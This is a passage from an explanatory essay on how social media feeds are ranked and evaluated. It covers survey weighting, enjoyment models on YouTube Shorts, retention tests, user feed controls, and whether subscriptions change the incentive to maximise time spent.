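| Answers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 24 | 4 | 28 |
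| Share satisfied | 80% | 40% | 70% |

The 70% is too high because comedy viewers supplied three quarters of the answers. To correct this, the company can weight each answer by the number of viewers it represents, about 33 for comedy and 100 for news, which lowers the share to 60%. Traverse and colleagues trained a model to estimate each person's chance of answering and weighted the answers accordingly. In live tests, ranking with the corrected predictions raised satisfaction.

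This works only if the news viewers who answered are typical of those who didn't. If unhappy news viewers are the least likely to answer, the true figure is below 60%, and the company has no data to reveal this.

One advantage of surveys over likes as a target is that the company picks who sees them, so a creator can't easily arrange for friends to fill them in. But a creator could still end every video by asking viewers to choose "satisfied". The company can also influence the result by trying different wordings and keeping the one that suits it.

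### Inferring enjoyment from behaviour

Engineers at Google have tried to combine many kinds of feedback into a better estimate of what people like. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, treat preference as a hidden quantity that viewing time, likes, dislikes and survey answers all measure imperfectly. They tested their model on YouTube Shorts.

One part of the model predicts each kind of feedback from the video's length, the viewer's usual habits and the circumstances of the session. Another part estimates how much this particular video raises or lowers that prediction for this viewer. The model adds the two on the log-odds scale, the *x* of logistic regression:

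log-odds = baseline + adjustment for this viewer and video

Suppose that 70% of viewers normally finish a 15-second clip and 20% finish a three-minute video, which gives baseline log-odds of 0.85 and −1.39. If one woman's adjustments are 0.5 for the clip and 1 for the video, her chances of finishing them become 79% and 40%. She is still more likely to finish the clip, but the video's larger adjustment suggests that it suits her better.

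The real model summarises these adjustments in three hidden numbers: how much a person watches, how actively she responds, and whether her response is favourable. The ranking score leaves out how actively she responds, because people also respond to things they dislike. In 2023, X gave replies a heavy weight without distinguishing favourable replies from unfavourable ones.

In a 14-day A/B test, YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" rose by 2.67%, and the measures YouTube used to check for side effects did not change. Chang and colleagues don't define the enjoyment metric or name the other measures, so outsiders can't tell whether the rise reflects what viewers reported or how they behaved, or whether viewers spent longer on Shorts.

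The model can correct a misleading signal when other signals contradict it, as when someone watches a whole video and then presses "dislike". This is harder when someone watches until 2 a.m. without enjoying it, presses nothing and ignores every survey, because their records look much like those of someone who is enjoying the videos.

### Why not ask about well-being?

A company could ask people how they feel about their lives, or about the app as a whole, rather than about single videos. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being.

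Detecting such small effects requires large tests. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 16/*d*² answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That comes to 6,400 answers for an effect of 0.05, and 160,000 for an effect of 0.01. If 2% of people reply, the company must ask 8 million people in each group to detect the smaller effect. A large platform could do this for a few major decisions a year, but not for every adjustment to its feed.

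Apps can pursue narrower goals more successfully. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that they struggled to raise general well-being but could, for example, reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers.

### Waiting to see who comes back

Apps can measure retention without surveying users, and it can reveal changes that attract people for a few weeks and then put them off. Cunningham and colleagues describe two such cases.

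| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook used fewer quality scores for some users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of Facebook's. Many workshop participants believed that several kinds of quality score raise long-run retention, including some that reduce engagement at first. They also reported that, on several platforms, at least one survey-trained model was associated with higher retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this in 2024. Meta and Kuaishou have since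 reported gains, but Kuaishou's was tiny.

Using retention to set the weights in a value model is difficult. A company would need many large experiments lasting months, and it can't simply compare users who saw different feeds, because those users differ in other ways. Engineers therefore look for quick signals that predict retention. Workshop participants favoured deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or writing a long comment, although rewarding long comments may lead to more long arguments.

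Retention can also reward habit. In the bonus experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about a third of the reduction in use remained over the three weeks after the payments stopped. If habits grow the same way they fade, a feature that adds ten minutes of use a day could still add about three after the company removes it, even if nobody likes the app any better. A long test should therefore be good at detecting clickbait, since people tire of it, but much worse at detecting autoplay, which becomes a habit.

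A company could test whether habit drives some visits by paying a random group of users to stay off the app for a month. If they then used the app less often than other users once the payments stopped, habit probably caused some of their earlier visits.

### Letting users describe their feed

Several apps now let people say directly what they want to see. The Indian Express' *Fed up with your feed?* reports that Threads users can ask for more or less of a topic for between one day and one week. Instagram shows people which topics it thinks they like and lets them change the list. But Bell (2026) points out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users can't ask it for more posts from accounts they follow. Facebook began accepting written requests in October, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization* (2026). Jagran's *अपनी भाषा में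 लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (2026) reports that YouTube has introduced a similar "Custom Feed".

A request that expires is useful during a basketball final but not for a lasting problem. For example, a woman recovering from an eating disorder would have to ask Threads to remove diet posts at least 52 times a year. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* speculates that Meta made an earlier version temporary because it would rather people relied on recommendations that keep them engaged for longer. Threads said it was temporary because people's interests change from moment to moment.

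People also find it hard to describe a good feed. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm she wants. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed in writing, then had a chatbot interview some of them and raise choices they might have missed. A language model used the descriptions to select and rank posts from Bluesky, a social network.

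Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. People who revised their description with written instructions but no interview split almost evenly. The interview therefore helped, but both feeds came from users' descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would beat a feed ranked by engagement.

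Some people may benefit more than others from being able to tell an app what they want. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 21 social media users who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants couldn't clearly connect what they did in an app with changes in their feeds, and they wanted ways to state their intentions explicitly. The group was too small to show how common this is.

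Controls can fail as targets too. If many people ask for "calm" posts, creators have a reason to label their posts as calm. Some people already report or block posts to make them less visible to others, so platforms limit how much reports and blocks count.

### How many people use the controls?

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of people on their services used any control other than the one for following accounts. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by, for example, prompting people and making controls easier to find.

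Defaults affect behaviour more than optional settings do. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that setting on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default. The second figure implies that about 65% turned the numbers back on, so many people will change a default that bothers them enough.

A company can also use one person's feedback to improve another person's feed. Facebook trained a model on light negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Feedback buttons can therefore help people who never press them. Test accounts suggest that TikTok's "Not Interested" button works for the person who presses it.

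The simplest control is a switch to a chronological feed, which needs little personal data and no prediction of viewing time. But it is bad for the company's business, since people whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A chronological feed also rewards accounts for posting often.

### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

Extra minutes don't directly raise a subscription service's income, but people who hardly use a service are more likely to cancel it. A company that watches for this has a reason to increase use. Suppose a service costs $10 a month:

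| Minutes a day | Chance of cancelling each month | Expected income per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | $100 |
| 40 | 4% | $250 |
| 120 | 3.9% | $256 |

In this invented example, the service gains $150 when a light user starts watching for 40 minutes a day, but only about $6 when that user goes from 40 minutes to two hours. The advert-funded app described earlier, which earns a quarter of a cent per minute, would make $6 every month from those extra 80 minutes a day. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to keep heavy users watching, but leave a strong incentive to turn light users into regular ones.

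Time spent can be a misleading target for a subscription company too. Regular viewers may keep paying because they like the catalogue, in which case using autoplay to increase viewing time won't stop anyone from cancelling. A manager who knows only that people who watch less are more likely to cancel might still make viewing time a target. Netflix relies mainly on subscriptions, and it still measured hours watched in its 2025 experiment.

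Unlike advertising, a subscription earns a service the full price from someone who has forgotten to cancel and never opens the app. A service that judged itself only by how many people keep paying would count that person as a success. If the service also sells a cheaper plan with adverts, it again has an incentive to increase the time people on that plan spend in the app.

This argument about incentives is hard to test by comparing existing services. Netflix and TikTok, for example, differ in how they make money, but also in what they show and how people use them.

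### What would companies do without outside pressure?

Ranking by predicted satisfaction changes what a feed optimises, so it can put a different video first. Break reminders and the two-hour limit that Meta accepted for teenagers are meant to curb time spent without changing the order of the videos. Such limits can help even when nobody knows how to measure satisfaction, but they also interrupt worthwhile sessions.

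Companies already use survey predictions and quality scores voluntarily, because these can raise engagement or retention. A patient company could also adopt a method like PEAR, which reduces engagement only slightly in simulations. Companies can also easily offer temporary requests, since few people use them. They have much less reason to make a chronological feed the default, or to set time limits that most users would have to switch off.

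Even a voluntary change may stop short of what is best for users. Suppose a company tries different weights on predicted satisfaction, with these invented results:

| Weight on satisfaction | Time spent | "Satisfied" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 1 | +0.5% | +1% |
| 2 | No change | +2% |
| 3 | −3% | +4% |

A company that wants to maximise time spent would choose a weight of 1, and one that only wants to keep time spent from falling would choose 2. Either could truthfully say that its users were more satisfied. Choosing 3 would mean accepting a 3% fall in time spent. A company might do that only if it expected better retention to make up the loss, or if a regulator, a court or its customers pushed it to.
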